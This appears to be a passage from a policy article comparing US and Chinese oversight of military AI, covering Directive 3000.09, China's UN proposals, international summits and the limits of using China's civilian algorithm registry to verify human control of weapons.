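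The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Civilian agencies publish lists of the AI they use, but the Defense Department does not have to. It does have a public policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before deployment. Outsiders can read the procedure but not the reviews, and the department can change the directive at any time. Cronin's contrast between a regulated American army and an unregulated Chinese one overstated how regulated the American side is.

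The military exemption is ordinary, but China differs mainly in how little information about military AI is available from other sources. It has no known public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. American military budgets list individual programmes, congressional auditors publish critical reports on them, and journalists can sue for documents. Chinese legislators and journalists have no comparable way to find out what the army is doing, and the 2025 measures make it risky for private citizens to post what they see.

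### What China has said and signed

Chinese diplomats have been more forthcoming about principles. In a 2021 position paper submitted to the United Nations, China urged countries not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. The following year it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, act without any human involvement, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people don't expect. A weapon would need all five features to be banned, so an army could keep almost any weapon by adding a way to stop it.

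China's votes and signatures are just as mixed. It abstained on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 but supported a broader resolution on military AI a year later. It endorsed the call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse the more detailed document from the Seoul summit in 2024.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed 20 voluntary principles. China and the United States did not sign, although the United States had backed both earlier texts. One principle encourages countries, where national security allows, to share information about how they oversee military AI, which is the kind of information most lacking about China.

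In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on a way to check that either country is keeping humans in control.

The prospects for going further looked modest in 2026. In February, Probasco and colleagues recommended that Washington talk to Beijing about AI that advises commanders, because two such systems could misinterpret each other in a crisis. They thought binding commitments were unlikely but hoped talks might produce minimum technical standards. By November, the chairmen of the two House committees were pressing for wider limits on Chinese models, according to IANS. Restrictions on civilian software make it harder to treat the civilian industry as neutral ground, though they do not rule out talks on weapons.

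### A civilian registry as a tool for verification

If the two countries went beyond the nuclear statement and promised to require human approval for every strike that an AI system recommends, Chinese officials might offer the algorithm registry as evidence of good faith.

If the CAC added dangerous capabilities to its tests and shared the results, American officials would know roughly how capable a model was before China's military adapted it. This would be most useful for models whose weights companies keep private, because foreign institutes can already test open models like Kimi K3. The CAC could also ask companies whether they supply their models to the military. A company could answer for its own contracts, but not for people who had downloaded the weights.

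The registry might be more valuable for practising cooperation. Officials from the two countries could compare how they test public chatbots for hacking skills, agree on what a test report should contain, and find out whether the other side answers questions honestly. Neither side would have to reveal military secrets, and both would gain some contacts and a shared vocabulary they could use if they ever negotiated about weapons.

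Verification itself is much harder. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but an army can copy a model in minutes, and two drones with identical hardware may differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for permission to fire. An American official with full access to the registry would find DeepSeek's entry and nothing about the command system built on it. Even if he learned that the system had an "approve" button, he would still need to know whether officers considered each recommendation or pressed the button every two seconds. To find out, he would have to watch an exercise or read the system's logs, and only the Central Military Commission, not the CAC, could arrange either.
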